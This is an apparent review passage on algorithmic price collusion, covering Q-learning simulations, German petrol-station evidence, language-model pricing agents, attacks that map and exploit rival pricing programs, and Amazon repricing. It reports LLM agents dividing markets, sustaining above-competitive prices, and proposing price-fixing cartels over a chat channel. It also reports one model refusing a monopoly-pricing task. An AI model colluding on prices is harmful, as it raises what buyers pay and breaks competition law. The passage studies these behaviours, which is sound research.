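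*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) finds that simple systems can keep prices above competitive levels by fitting a demand curve and then charging the most profitable price on it. This happens without any punishment or learned threat, and the programs do not need to be exactly synchronised. The result matters for real markets because such systems are easier to build than Q-learning systems and need much less training.

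The fixed random prices that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues studied can keep a rival's price high even if the rival makes no mistakes. Suppose two sellers offer an identical product that costs nothing to make, and buyers will pay up to 100. Whatever B does, seller A charges 100 half the time and 40 half the time, at random. If B charges 39, it always makes the sale and earns 39. If B charges 99, it makes the sale only half the time but earns 49.5 on average. B therefore charges 99, and A makes the sale whenever it charges 40, which earns it 20 per round on average.

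Researchers disagree about which of these explanations applies to Q-learning. Calvano and colleagues themselves raise doubts about a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak, in which firms using Q-learning to choose quantities produced less than the competitive amount. Output was even lower when the programs had no memory and gave no weight to future profits. Punishment can't explain that result, which looks more like a failure to learn.

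In 2021, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes analysed pricing algorithms that explored mechanically. A program can do this if its initial estimate for every price is too high. Each estimate falls once the program has tried that price, so it moves on to the next. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that programs which explore at random do learn genuine collusion, and that the difference lies in how the programs explore. In their own 2020 tests, however, programs with very high initial estimates and no random exploration reached almost the full cartel profit. A large profit gain is therefore weak evidence that programs have learned to punish price cuts.

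*Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that Q-learning programs with limited experimentation can settle on stable high prices that may or may not be consistent with each firm's incentives. In the main 2020 setting, both programs were playing a best response to each other in about half the sessions. Across all sessions, switching to a best response would have raised a program's discounted profit by only 0.2% on average. Together with the forced price cuts, this is good evidence that learned punishment sustained most of the high prices in that setting, but results in other settings need to be tested separately.

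### "Artificial stupidity" in financial markets

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found both mechanisms in one simulated market. Several speculators receive private information about what an asset is worth and choose how much to trade. The market also has "noise traders", who trade for unrelated reasons, and a market maker, who sets the price after seeing the total order. The larger the speculators' orders, the more the price moves against them. If they all trade less on good news, each earns more, much as A and B earned more by producing 22.5 units each instead of 30.

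When Q-learning programs replaced the speculators, they learned this restraint without communicating. Each program tracked the previous price and the asset's previous and current true values. When there was little noise trading and many investors ignored news about the asset, a large price move on the news showed that someone had traded aggressively. All the programs then traded aggressively in the next round, which reduced everyone's profit. After a moderate price move, they stayed cautious. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy, and it works without any program seeing the others' trades.

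Dou and colleagues describe how the programs learned to trade cautiously. Aggressive trading seemed best at first because opponents were still choosing at random, but the programs lowered their estimates of its value once everyone traded that way. Through occasional exploration, they then found that cautious trading earned more after moderate price moves, and trading cautiously made such moves more common.

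With more noise the last price became too unreliable for this, but profits often stayed above the competitive level. Dou and colleagues attribute this to a learning bias they call "artificial stupidity". If noise traders happen to buy at the same moment as the program, they push up the price, and the harm is greatest when the program's order is large. The program then lowers its estimate of the value of large orders and stops placing them, so it rarely gathers the evidence that would correct the estimate. Good luck makes large orders look too attractive, but the program then places more of them, and ordinary results soon bring the estimate back down. Over time the programs discard aggressive strategies that would have been profitable.

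Brown (2025) objected in a Bloomberg Law column, *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, that collusion means a secret agreement, while the study itself reports no agreement, communication or intent. Economists have long used the term "tacit collusion" for collusion without an agreement, so the objection is weak against the price-trigger result. It is stronger against artificial stupidity, because Dou and colleagues don't require punishment for an outcome to count as collusive. They require only that the speculators earn more than the benchmark by holding back, and that each could gain for one round by trading harder at the others' expense. Under Harrington's definition, only the price-trigger result would be collusion.

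### How much the simulations prove

Q-learning takes a very long time to reach collusive outcomes. At intermediate settings, Calvano and colleagues' algorithms needed 850,000 rounds on average, which is 19 months if the sellers change prices every minute and more than 2,300 years if they do so daily. *Artificial Collusion*, an article in *Management Science*, argues that Q-learning can learn collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective. With a discount factor of 0.95, a dollar earned 100 rounds from now is worth less than a cent today, so collusion that begins after 850,000 rounds is worth almost nothing to the program. A firm that reprices every minute would have a discount factor very close to 1, but Q-learning works poorly at such values.

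Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before learning is complete, and that firms could train their programs in simulation before using them. They tested how well such training carries over by giving each trained program a new partner. The profit gain fell at once from 0.85 to about 0.20, so most of what a program had learned worked only with its old partner. The gain then recovered almost to its old level in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Training in advance would therefore shorten the process, but a tenth of the original 850,000 rounds would still take 233 years if prices were set once a day.

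*Artificial Collusion* also objects that the competitors are committed to the same algorithm. Two real firms might buy different software, install it months apart, or replace it when profits disappoint. The 2020 study does not adequately address this. It varies the firms' costs and product quality, but both firms always use some form of Q-learning, and Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that coordination may be easier between programs of the same class. When they tested programs with new partners, those partners had also trained in an identical market. The objection is weaker where competitors buy their software from the same supplier.

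The results depend more on the partner than on the market. The profit gain fell as more sellers joined, as theory predicts, but stayed well above zero.

| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Main setting, two sellers | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| One seller's unit cost is 0.25 instead of 1 | 0.71 |
| Demand rises and falls at random (larger swings) | 0.70 |
| 100 available prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |
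| Identical products | above 0.77 |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 0.60 |

The gain falls with more sellers partly because the table grows, from 3,375 cells with two sellers to about 50,000 with three and over 750,000 with four. When Calvano and colleagues gave three sellers more time to explore, the gain rose to about 0.75. Early laboratory experiments with people rarely found tacit collusion among three sellers and almost never among four, though some later experiments found more collusion.

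When one seller comes and goes, the evidence that the programs learned to collude is weaker than the profit gain suggests. Both programs played a best response in fewer than 10% of sessions, punishments were mild, and cutting the price was often profitable. Prices stayed high at least partly because the programs had not learned well. The clearer results from a permanent duopoly may therefore not carry over to real marketplaces, where sellers come and go.

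Better learners might compete more. If prices are high only because programs have missed a profitable undercut, a competitor with better software will find it and take their customers. Undercutting is less profitable when the programs have learned to punish it. In the main setting, even a perfect optimiser could gain almost nothing by leaving the high price against a fully trained program. A rival has more options if it interferes before the program finishes learning, or if it knows how the program updates its table, as later sections describe.

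Tests with more advanced learners are still less common. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network, which lets the program apply what it learns about one price to similar prices. Tai, who applied Q-learning to auctions in which suppliers bid for a contract, thinks the deep version is probably closer to current practice and better suited to fine price grids. A 2021 study by Hettich used a more advanced method than the table, and *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* lists it among the studies in which reinforcement learning converged to high prices.

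### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which must report their prices to a public database. Pricing software that its sellers describe as AI became widely available in Germany in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses the price data to study what happened to margins when stations adopted the software.

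The researchers had no list of stations that had adopted pricing software, so they inferred adoption from behaviour. For each station, they looked for sudden changes in how many times a day it changed its prices, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. On each of these four measures, they picked the week with the strongest statistical evidence of a break. They counted a station as an adopter if its breaks on at least two measures fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified. Most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, which is when the tools became widely available, judging by the software companies' marketing.

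Stations that buy pricing software may differ from those that don't. For example, a station that expects to become more profitable might be more willing to invest, and its margins would then rise even if the software did nothing. To account for this, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. They used this measure because headquarters often help pay for new technology, so a station's adoption depends partly on decisions made outside its local market.

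Adoption raised margins by about 15%, according to a summary article of the same title by two members of the team, Clark and Ershov (2023). The effect was much stronger at stations with local competitors than at those without. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none had. An earlier draft by Assad and colleagues (2020) reported smaller increases of 9% on average and 28% in duopolies where both stations adopted. It found no change in duopolies where only one did.

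This pattern is the strongest evidence. Software that only predicts demand better should also help a station with no competitors and a station that adopts it alone. An increase that appears only when all the competitors adopt the software suggests that it changed how they competed.

Once all stations in a market had adopted pricing algorithms, each also became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price increase. Clark and Ershov compare this to punishment. A station that expects an instant response has little to gain from cutting first. But stations in a competitive market also match price cuts, and researchers couldn't force one of these programs to cut its price and observe the response, as they can in a simulation.

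The study cannot show how the software kept margins high, because the researchers never saw the code and could not tell which program a station used. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one developer, a2i Systems. If competitors share a supplier, its program might coordinate their prices through a common design or pooled data, without the learning that the simulations describe. The adoption dates are also uncertain, because they were inferred from breaks in pricing that a new manager or pricing policy could also cause. If a brand changed its pricing policy everywhere when it introduced the software, predicting adoption from the brand's other stations would not separate the effect of the software from that of the policy.

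The German software is unlikely to have learned the way the simulated programs did. A station that changed its price ten times a day would need 233 years to complete 850,000 rounds. According to Clark and Ershov, commercial programs start with historical data on prices, sales and costs, and then keep adjusting to new data. The petrol study supports the concern that pricing software can weaken competition, but it does not confirm that the software does so through Q-learning.

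## How language-model agents collude on prices

A language-model agent can choose a sensible price in its first round because its model's training text covers price wars, cartels and competition law. It doesn't need the 850,000 rounds of practice that make Q-learning look impractical. The agent's owner can change its prices by rewording a sentence in its instructions, and an agent with a chat channel can propose a price to a competitor.

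A language model's background knowledge makes its high prices harder to interpret. A Q-learning program starts with no information about cartels, so if it punishes price cuts, it learned to do so from its own profits. A language-model agent may keep its price high because it predicts that its rival would retaliate against a cut, but it may also be repeating textbook advice against price wars or doing what its instructions seem to imply.

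### GPT-4 in the logit market

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of language-model agents into the logit market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning. The benchmark price in that market is 1.47 and the cartel price is 1.92. They first tested which of five models could price well without a competitor. Only GPT-4 found the monopoly price, and it did so in all three of its runs. Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its three runs, once explaining that its advice could "manipulate prices or take advantage of consumers".

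In each round, an agent received its unit cost, a price above which no customer would buy, and both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 rounds. It also received two text files from its previous round, one for plans and one for insights. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so these files carried information from one round to the next. When Fish and her co-authors erased both files in the monopoly test, the agent found the monopoly price in only 6 of 12 runs, compared with all 12 when the files were intact.

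The instructions didn't mention collusion or retaliation, and the agents could not communicate with each other and had no way to know that their competitor was also a program. There were two versions of the instructions, P1 and P2, and both made long-run profit the top priority. P1 added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". P2 encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and noted that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales volume.

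The experiment ran each version 21 times, for 300 rounds per run, in late 2023 and early 2024. Over the last 50 rounds, P2 agents charged 1.69 on average, about halfway between the benchmark and the cartel price. P1 agents charged substantially more, sometimes above the cartel price, and their combined profits came close to those of a cartel. P2 contained no extra information about demand. When asked directly, agents with either version said in 20 out of 20 trials that pricing below the competitor would usually increase sales.

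The wording of the instructions mattered even more in an auction. Two agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same known amount to both, and the higher bidder won and paid its own bid. Competition should push both bids up to the item's full value, leaving no profit. The agents earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value when told that lower bids mean lower payments, but only 0.6% when told that higher bids win more often.

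### The evidence on price wars

Fish and colleagues then looked for a motive in the agents' plans. Of 88,419 sentences, only 239 mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. P1 agents wrote about 60% of those 221 sentences.

To test whether such thoughts affected prices, the researchers reset each run to an early round, erased the agent's insights, and replaced its plans with a single sentence, such as advice to avoid drastic price cuts because they could start a price war. Across 3,024 trials, the next price was on average 0.039 higher than in the original run, less than a tenth of the gap between the benchmark and the cartel price. The rise was larger for P2 agents (0.058) than for P1 agents (0.020), perhaps because P1 agents were already cautious.

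Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by 0.038. Both interventions erased the old notes, so the missing notes cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions. The content of the plans therefore influenced prices. It is less clear that the agents feared retaliation, since an agent that finds "avoid a price war" in its own plans may simply treat the note as an instruction and raise its price.

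The prices themselves give only weak evidence of punishment. When one P1 agent's price was 10 cents lower, its competitor's next price was about 1 cent lower on average, compared with about 0.2 cents for P2 agents. Competitive sellers match price cuts too, so a 1-cent response is little evidence of collusion. In the Q-learning simulations, by contrast, a forced cut from 1.78 made the rival drop its price to about 1.54. The researchers' method lets them reset a run and change anything in it, so they could have forced a price cut too, but they used it to change the notes.

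### Dividing the market

Firms can also collude by staying out of each other's markets. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, studied two firms that could each produce two products for 50 rounds. Each product's price was 100 minus half its total quantity. In the main version, one firm could make the first product for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs were the reverse.

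If the firms compete, each makes 46.7 units of the product that costs it less to make and 26.7 of the other. Both products sell for 63.33, and each firm earns 1,444 per round. If each firm makes only its lower-cost product and acts as a monopolist, it sells 60 units at 70 and earns 1,800. A firm that re-enters its competitor's market with 20 units gains 200 that round. If competition then resumes permanently, the firm earns 356 less in every later round, so even fairly impatient firms have reason to stay out.

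Lin and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, each paired with a copy of itself. The agents could not communicate and did not know each other's profits. In one run that the researchers describe as textbook collusion, two GPT-4.1 agents divided the products completely. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid, fell to 73% of its competitive level. Full collusion would have reduced it to 67%.

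GPT-4.1 agents also colluded in a run where the two unit costs were 49 and 50, so collusion did not require a large cost difference. Many of the models divided the markets, but only a few restricted output enough to hurt buyers. Specialisation also has a legitimate benefit, because each product comes from the firm that can make it more cheaply.

Agents never returned to a market they had left, which Lin and colleagues interpret as awareness that the competitor would retaliate. But an agent that had stopped considering the other product would also stay out. To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher would have to force one firm back into the market and see how the other responds.

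### When agents can talk

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post by the user lechmazur on the forum LessWrong, describes a simulated auction with an optional chat channel. The project was independent and was not peer reviewed. Each game had three buyers and three sellers, all language-model agents, and lasted eight rounds. When a buyer's bid and a seller's asking price matched, the two traded at the midpoint, so sellers gained from higher asking prices as long as they still found a buyer.

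Each agent had instructions to maximise its total profit. The instructions compared the chat channel to WhatsApp, suggested no use for it, and allowed agents to stay silent. Sellers still used it to fix prices. One seller wrote to another, "Let's set all asks at 63 next cycle." An o4-mini seller announced that it would ask 79, told the others to ask at least 80 so that it would get the sale, and proposed that they take turns.

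OpenAI's o3 model then read the records and gave each agent an "illegality score" out of 10. The share of games with a score of 7 or more ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. It was 71% for DeepSeek R1, 51% for o3 itself, 39% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier.

These percentages are hard to rely on. In the post, lechmazur doesn't state how many games each one is based on, and o3 judged a contest it also took part in. The scores measure what the agents wrote, not how much prices rose. For games in which sellers could not message one another, lechmazur gives only examples rather than an overall rate, so readers can't tell how much messaging contributed.

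In one of those examples, which received a score of 10, a DeepSeek R1 seller told a buyer to bid 50 while it asked 14, so that they would trade at 32 ahead of everyone else. The deal may have cheated the other traders, but it was not a sellers' cartel and would not necessarily have raised prices. The instructions may also have encouraged rule-breaking by describing the agents as "solely" execution algorithms and stating that another system handled risk checks.

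The messages are still good evidence that agents will propose a cartel without being asked. A controlled comparison would run the same games with and without the message channel and measure the prices. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* takes this approach, varying whether the agents can communicate, which model they run on and what pressure they are under. Agents in a simulated vending business, described later, also formed cartels when they could write to one another.

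### Newer models and more varied markets

GPT-4 is now several generations old. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the P1 experiment with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The average price was 1.79, clearly still above the competitive level. Profits were only about 43% of the way from the benchmark to the cartel level, probably because some agents charged too much or failed to match each other.

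*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested whether high prices simply reflect a high starting point that the agents never revise. Using a small DeepSeek model, it started both agents within 5 cents of the benchmark and removed the planning file. The agents still learned to collude over 300 rounds, and random noise, if anything, made the collusion slightly worse.

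In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the agents' goals, information and competitors. Their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open model from 2025. "Patient" agents had instructions to maximise long-term profit, while "short-sighted" agents prioritised immediate profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive benchmark |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
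| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
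| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between the sellers weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. The jump with three sellers may be partly due to how collusion was measured, since an extra seller in the logit market lowers the competitive price and raises the cartel price, which widens the gap between them.

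However, having four sellers does not reliably prevent collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* placed four agents in a logit market with a benchmark price of 1.33 and a cartel price of 2.05. It used the cheapest current models from four companies, with reasoning set to a minimum, and ran each combination 20 times for 200 rounds each. The profit gain is again 0 at the benchmark price and 1 at the cartel price.

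| Four sellers | Average profit gain | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| GPT-5 nano | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

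Four Claude sellers charged 43% more than the benchmark, while Keppo's four DeepSeek-R1 sellers charged 11% more. The two studies used different prompts and markets, but the choice of model seems to matter at least as much as the number of sellers. GPT-5 nano's figure is negative because its prices usually drifted so far above the cartel level that customers stopped buying, not because its sellers competed.

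Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Across all combinations, the average profit gain was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in uniform ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Prices tended to stay high in markets with two Gemini sellers because Gemini always opened at 3.00 and stopped cutting its price while it was still fairly high. Only the market with one of each model was clearly more competitive than the uniform markets. *Institutional AI* (2026) repeated Lin's market-division game with newer models and found a similar result. *Who Leads and Who Collects* found that pairs from different companies colluded about as much as identical pairs.

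The agents that charged less than their rivals earned more. When two Gemini agents faced two DeepSeek agents, the DeepSeek agents charged about 6 cents less and had a profit gain of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the Gemini agents. When the P1 and P2 agents in the earlier GPT-4 study competed with each other, both charged more than the benchmark, but P2 charged less than P1 and earned more.

### Collusion, textbook advice or obedience?

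The wording of P1 may invite high prices, since an agent could reasonably read a warning against undermining profitability as a warning against price cuts. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), which tried both prompts on GPT-4o, labels P1 the "Collusive" prompt. But prices stayed above the benchmark even under P2, which comes close to recommending undercutting. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, the Claude and Gemini agents also kept prices high, though their instructions asked for long-run profit without mentioning undercutting or coordination.

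It is harder to rule out that the agents set high prices because they are repeating textbook advice. Keppo and colleagues ran the best existing control, using a pair of short-sighted agents. With the same model in the same market, changing only the time horizon removed the high prices. The model could therefore find the competitive price and did not favour high prices in every situation. But textbooks teach that patient firms can sustain a cartel and impatient ones cannot, so a model repeating textbook advice would produce the same result.

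Fish and colleagues tried a milder change, telling agents to prefer earlier profit to later profit. Prices stayed at about 1.69, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often. The steady prices are weak evidence against collusion, because only severe impatience should break up a cartel in this market. If firms punish a price cut by returning permanently to competitive prices, any discount factor above about 0.39 can sustain the cartel price.

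Some runs in *Who Leads and Who Collects* look much more like recitation, with agents using the vocabulary of collusion without having found a profitable price. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini markets, every seller stayed at its opening price of 3.00, far above the cartel price. Each earned 0.034 a round, less than half the competitive profit, and any one of them could have earned about 0.54 by cutting its price to 1.80. The agents still described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had reason to leave.

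Even at more sensible prices, the Gemini and Claude agents rarely punished undercutting after the first 30 rounds. When a rival newly undercut them by at least a cent, Gemini sellers cut their own price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers 18%. Both had done so about half the time in the early rounds. These undercuts arose naturally and some may have been too small to notice, so forced cuts of a fixed size would be a better test. But under Harrington's narrower definition, which requires reward and punishment, the evidence that these settled markets were collusive is weak.

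Testing an agent against a rival that cannot retaliate would separate these explanations more directly. Suppose an agent in the two-seller market sees 100 rounds in which its competitor charged 1.92 regardless of the agent's own price. The agent's best price is about 1.66, which earns 0.41 a round instead of the 0.34 it would earn by also charging 1.92. An agent that had kept its price high only because it expected punishment should now undercut. One that was repeating advice about price wars, or obeying a prompt that seemed to discourage price cuts, would probably stay near 1.92. Neither Fish and colleagues nor *Who Leads and Who Collects* reports such a control. The closest is Keppo's Q-learning program, which has stopped learning but may still react to prices according to its table.

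To test whether the agent is repeating advice or obeying its prompt, researchers could then change the wording. If the agent undercuts after they replace P1 with a neutral request for profit, P1 had kept it from undercutting. If it still doesn't undercut, they could remove the business language and ask it to choose numbers, much as Harbring and Irlenbusch did with their students. Lin and colleagues took a step in this direction by using a two-product game that the models were less likely to have seen in training.

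The distinction also matters to competitors. If an agent stays at 1.92 out of habit, a rival that cuts its price to 1.66 and keeps it there will earn 0.41 a round, and the agent will earn only 0.20.

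## Exploiting a rival's pricing algorithm and driving rivals out

A seller can exploit a rival's pricing only if it knows how the rival sets prices. Where prices are public, it can learn this by changing its own price and recording how the rival responds. Rocher and colleagues turned this into a systematic attack and tested it on three Q-learning programs from earlier research, one by Klein, one by Calvano and colleagues, and one from a 2002 article by Tesauro and Kephart.

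### Mapping a rival's reactions

Each program trained against a copy of itself and then stopped learning. After that, its next price depended only on its own and its competitor's current prices. Neither seller had any costs, and prices ran from 0 to 1 in 25 steps. The attacker started with no information about the program.

The attack has three stages. In the first, the attacker records what the rival charges next after each pair of current prices, its own and the rival's. The attacker can choose its own next price, so each pair can lead to about 25 others. It begins with random prices, then repeatedly takes the shortest known route to the nearest pair it hasn't visited, until it has seen every pair it can reach. This took at most 1,753 price changes.

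In the second stage, the attacker looks for the loop on the map with the highest average profit per round. A loop may be a single pair of prices that repeats or a sequence of pairs that returns to its start. A standard method from graph theory finds the most profitable loop without checking every one. In the third stage, the attacker steers the market to that loop by the shortest route and stays on it.

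Rocher and colleagues also ran a version in which the attacker looked for the loop with the highest average profit for both sellers. They call this "adversarial collusion". The table shows profits per round, with the rival's first.

| Rival's program | How buyers choose | Two copies of the program | Attacker exploits the rival | Attacker raises both profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesauro and Kephart | All buy from the cheaper seller | 0.002 / 0.003 | 0.000 / 0.600 | 0.300 / 0.300 |
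| Klein | All buy from the cheaper seller, but fewer buy at higher prices | 0.091 / 0.091 | 0.000 / 0.243 | 0.091 / 0.091 |
| Calvano and colleagues | Logit demand | 0.278 / 0.233 | 0.229 / 0.363 | 0.255 / 0.255 |

In the first two markets, the rival kept its price high while the attacker undercut it and took every customer. In Klein's market, the attacker earned 97% of the maximum monopoly profit of 0.25, even though its rival was still in business.

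The third rival did much better, earning a profit of 0.229 even though it was exploited. Judging by the profits that Rocher and colleagues give for sample prices, the market appears to be the usual logit market with the unit cost subtracted from every price, which makes the benchmark profit under one-shot competition 0.223. Buyers did worse than under one-shot competition because both sellers charged well above the benchmark price.

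### When it pays to share

A firm whose profit suddenly falls to zero will probably switch its program off or retrain it. Rocher and colleagues simulated this as an arms race, in which the rival retrained its program against the attacker and the attacker then mapped the new version. The attacker earned high profits against Tesauro and Kephart's program for three episodes, after which neither side earned anything. Profits also declined in the other two markets, although the attacker could still exploit each retrained version for a while. An attacker that raises both firms' profits gives its rival no reason to intervene.

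Whether sharing earns more than exploitation depends on how long the exploitation would last. If the attacker would earn nothing once the rival intervened, sharing is better in the first market when exploitation would last less than half the time. In Klein's market the threshold is 37%, because exploitation earns 0.243 and sharing earns 0.091. A rival that can recover only by relearning through live trading would be vulnerable for a long time, since Klein's program trained for 10 million rounds and the attacker needed fewer than 1,500 to map it. But an owner who checks the accounts every week could turn the program off long before it had relearned.

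In a further test, the attacker took a middle course, maximising its own profit while keeping the rival's within 0.04 of its earlier level. Against Klein's program, it earned 0.186, twice what it earned by sharing. The rival's profit fell by about a third, from 0.091 to 0.062, though Rocher and colleagues describe it as stable. They think that sharing equally would last longer, because under the middle course the rival can still see that the attacker is earning far more.

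The sharing results are less striking when compared with the total profit two copies of each program earn in ordinary play against each other. The attacker's sharing strategy beat that total only in the first market and roughly matched it in the other two. The attack matters mainly because one firm can produce this outcome alone, against a rival that runs different software and is unaware of the attack.

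An earlier experiment suggests that an algorithm can also push people into colluding. *Algorithmic Collusion in Cournot Duopoly Market* (2018) describes laboratory duopolies in which people competed against an "extortion" algorithm designed for this purpose. The human players gradually moved towards collusion, and total welfare steadily declined.

### What the attack needs

The attack depends most on the rival responding to the same prices in the same way each time. If the rival's program is still learning, or also responds to its stock, its costs or the time of day, the same pair of prices can produce a different response later, and the attacker's map of those responses will be wrong. Rocher and colleagues also let the attacker assume that both firms had the same costs and faced the same demand. The attacker therefore estimated the rival's profit at any pair of prices from its own profit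 when the two prices were swapped.

Twenty-five price steps is also very few. A product that could sell for $10 to $30 has about 2,000 possible prices in whole cents, or 4 million pairs of prices. A seller that changed its price 1,000 times a day would need about 11 years to visit each pair once. A practical attacker would have to stop early or guess the rival's response from similar prices. In some markets, an attacker loses little by stopping early. Against the Tesauro–Kephart and Klein programs, the attacker found the best shared loop after fewer than 440 steps, but against the third program it needed 1,451.

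Adding sellers enlarges the map in the same way, from 625 points with two sellers to 15,625 with three and 390,625 with four. The attack still worked with three sellers. Against two copies of Klein's program, the attacker earned 0.238 and both rivals earned nothing. But sharing became less attractive. Against two Tesauro–Kephart programs, the attacker earned 0.280 by exploiting them and only 0.020 by sharing, so sharing would make sense only if retraining were a very serious risk.

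Simple repricing rules, like the two Eisen worked out for the fly book, don't require a map this large. Rocher and colleagues suggest that a competitor could have led such a program to raise its price to the most buyers would pay and kept it there, instead of letting the price climb into the millions.

### Playing against a program that keeps learning

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies a rival that never stops learning. The paper assumes that the rival has "no regret", meaning that over many rounds it earns almost as much per round as it would have by always taking the single action that was best in hindsight. Many standard learning algorithms have this guarantee.

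The guarantee makes the learner predictable. Suppose firm B in the duopoly uses such a program and A produces 45 units every round. B's best single quantity in hindsight is 22.5, so its program must choose that quantity, or something very close to it, in almost every round. A then gains about as much as it did when its owner set λ = 1, but B doesn't have to know A's reward. Deng and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Under mild assumptions, a firm can earn almost its Stackelberg value, which is what it would earn if it publicly committed to a strategy and its rival then made the best reply. The firm doesn't need to know which no-regret algorithm its rival uses.

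When firms choose prices, this kind of exploitation can benefit the learner. In the two-seller logit market, the best fixed price against a learner is about 1.64, and the learner responds with about 1.55. Buyers pay more, so the firm that commits to the fixed price earns 0.237, slightly above the benchmark profit of 0.223, and the learner earns 0.295.

A firm can sometimes earn more than the Stackelberg value by changing its behaviour midway. Many learning algorithms are "mean-based", meaning they nearly always choose the action with the best total record so far. An opponent can build up a misleading record and then exploit it. Suppose A chooses between X and Y, B chooses among three options, and their payoffs are as follows.

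| | B picks 1 | B picks 2 | B picks 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A picks X | A 0, B 0.1 | A −2, B −1 | A −2, B 0 |
| A picks Y | A 0, B −1 | A −2, B 1 | A 2, B 0 |

A wants B to pick option 3 while A plays Y. If A committed to playing Y more than half the time, B would prefer option 2, so no commitment earns A more than zero. But suppose B's program picks the option that would have earned B the most so far, and A plays X for 1,000 rounds and then Y for 1,000 rounds. After the first 1,000 rounds, options 1, 2 and 3 have totals of 100, −1,000 and 0. Once A switches to Y, option 1 loses its lead within about 100 rounds. B then picks option 3 for about 900 rounds, while option 2's total recovers from −1,000. A earns 2 in each of those rounds, or about 1,800 in all.

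B finishes with about zero, and no single option played every round would have earned it more, so by the usual standard it has no regret. Yet it would have gained 900 by picking option 2 every time it picked option 3. A stricter standard, "no swap regret", counts this kind of mistake. Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent can't earn more than the Stackelberg value in the long run against a learner that meets this standard. A firm worried about manipulation can defend itself by using a known procedure to convert an ordinary no-regret algorithm into one that meets it.

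The Stackelberg value is also the most a manipulator can earn when the learner has only two options, or when one side's gain is always the other's loss. For example, if A and B both score themselves at λ = 1, A can't raise its long-run average score above zero by manipulating B's program.

Finding the best way to manipulate a mean-based learner generally requires planning a path through all the possible records of its actions. Deng and colleagues left open how to compute that path. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) and *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) examine how hard such problems are. A real firm could settle for a manipulation that is good enough, but the theorems also assume that the firm knows what every outcome is worth to its rival.

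### Price rises at night on Amazon

Much simpler exploitation already happens on Amazon. Many sellers there use a rule that undercuts rivals' prices down to a set minimum. This works well against sellers who rarely change their prices. When two sellers use such rules against each other, the price falls until one of them reaches its minimum.

Repricing companies responded with "resetting" strategies. Suppose two sellers have undercut each other down to $15. At four in the morning, one of them raises its price to $20, losing almost no sales because few people are shopping. The other seller's rule is still to price one cent below the competition, so its price rises to $19.99. By the time customers wake up, both prices are high and the undercutting starts again.

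In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff found that firms that started using repricing tools cut their prices by 16.93%, and market prices fell by 9.67%. But when a seller adopted a resetting strategy in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, competitors' prices and market prices both eventually rose by 11.4%. Buyers can therefore lose the early benefit once sellers learn to exploit each other's undercutting rules.

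In Musolff's model, the average price over such a cycle equals the monopoly price, so buyers gain little from the undercutting. For example, suppose the cheaper seller serves the whole market in the duopoly from earlier, where the monopoly price is 75. The sellers' combined profit is 2,025 at that price and 1,925 at either 65 or 85. A cycle between 85 and 65 therefore gives them at least 95% of the monopoly profit, before accounting for the sales they lose during resets.

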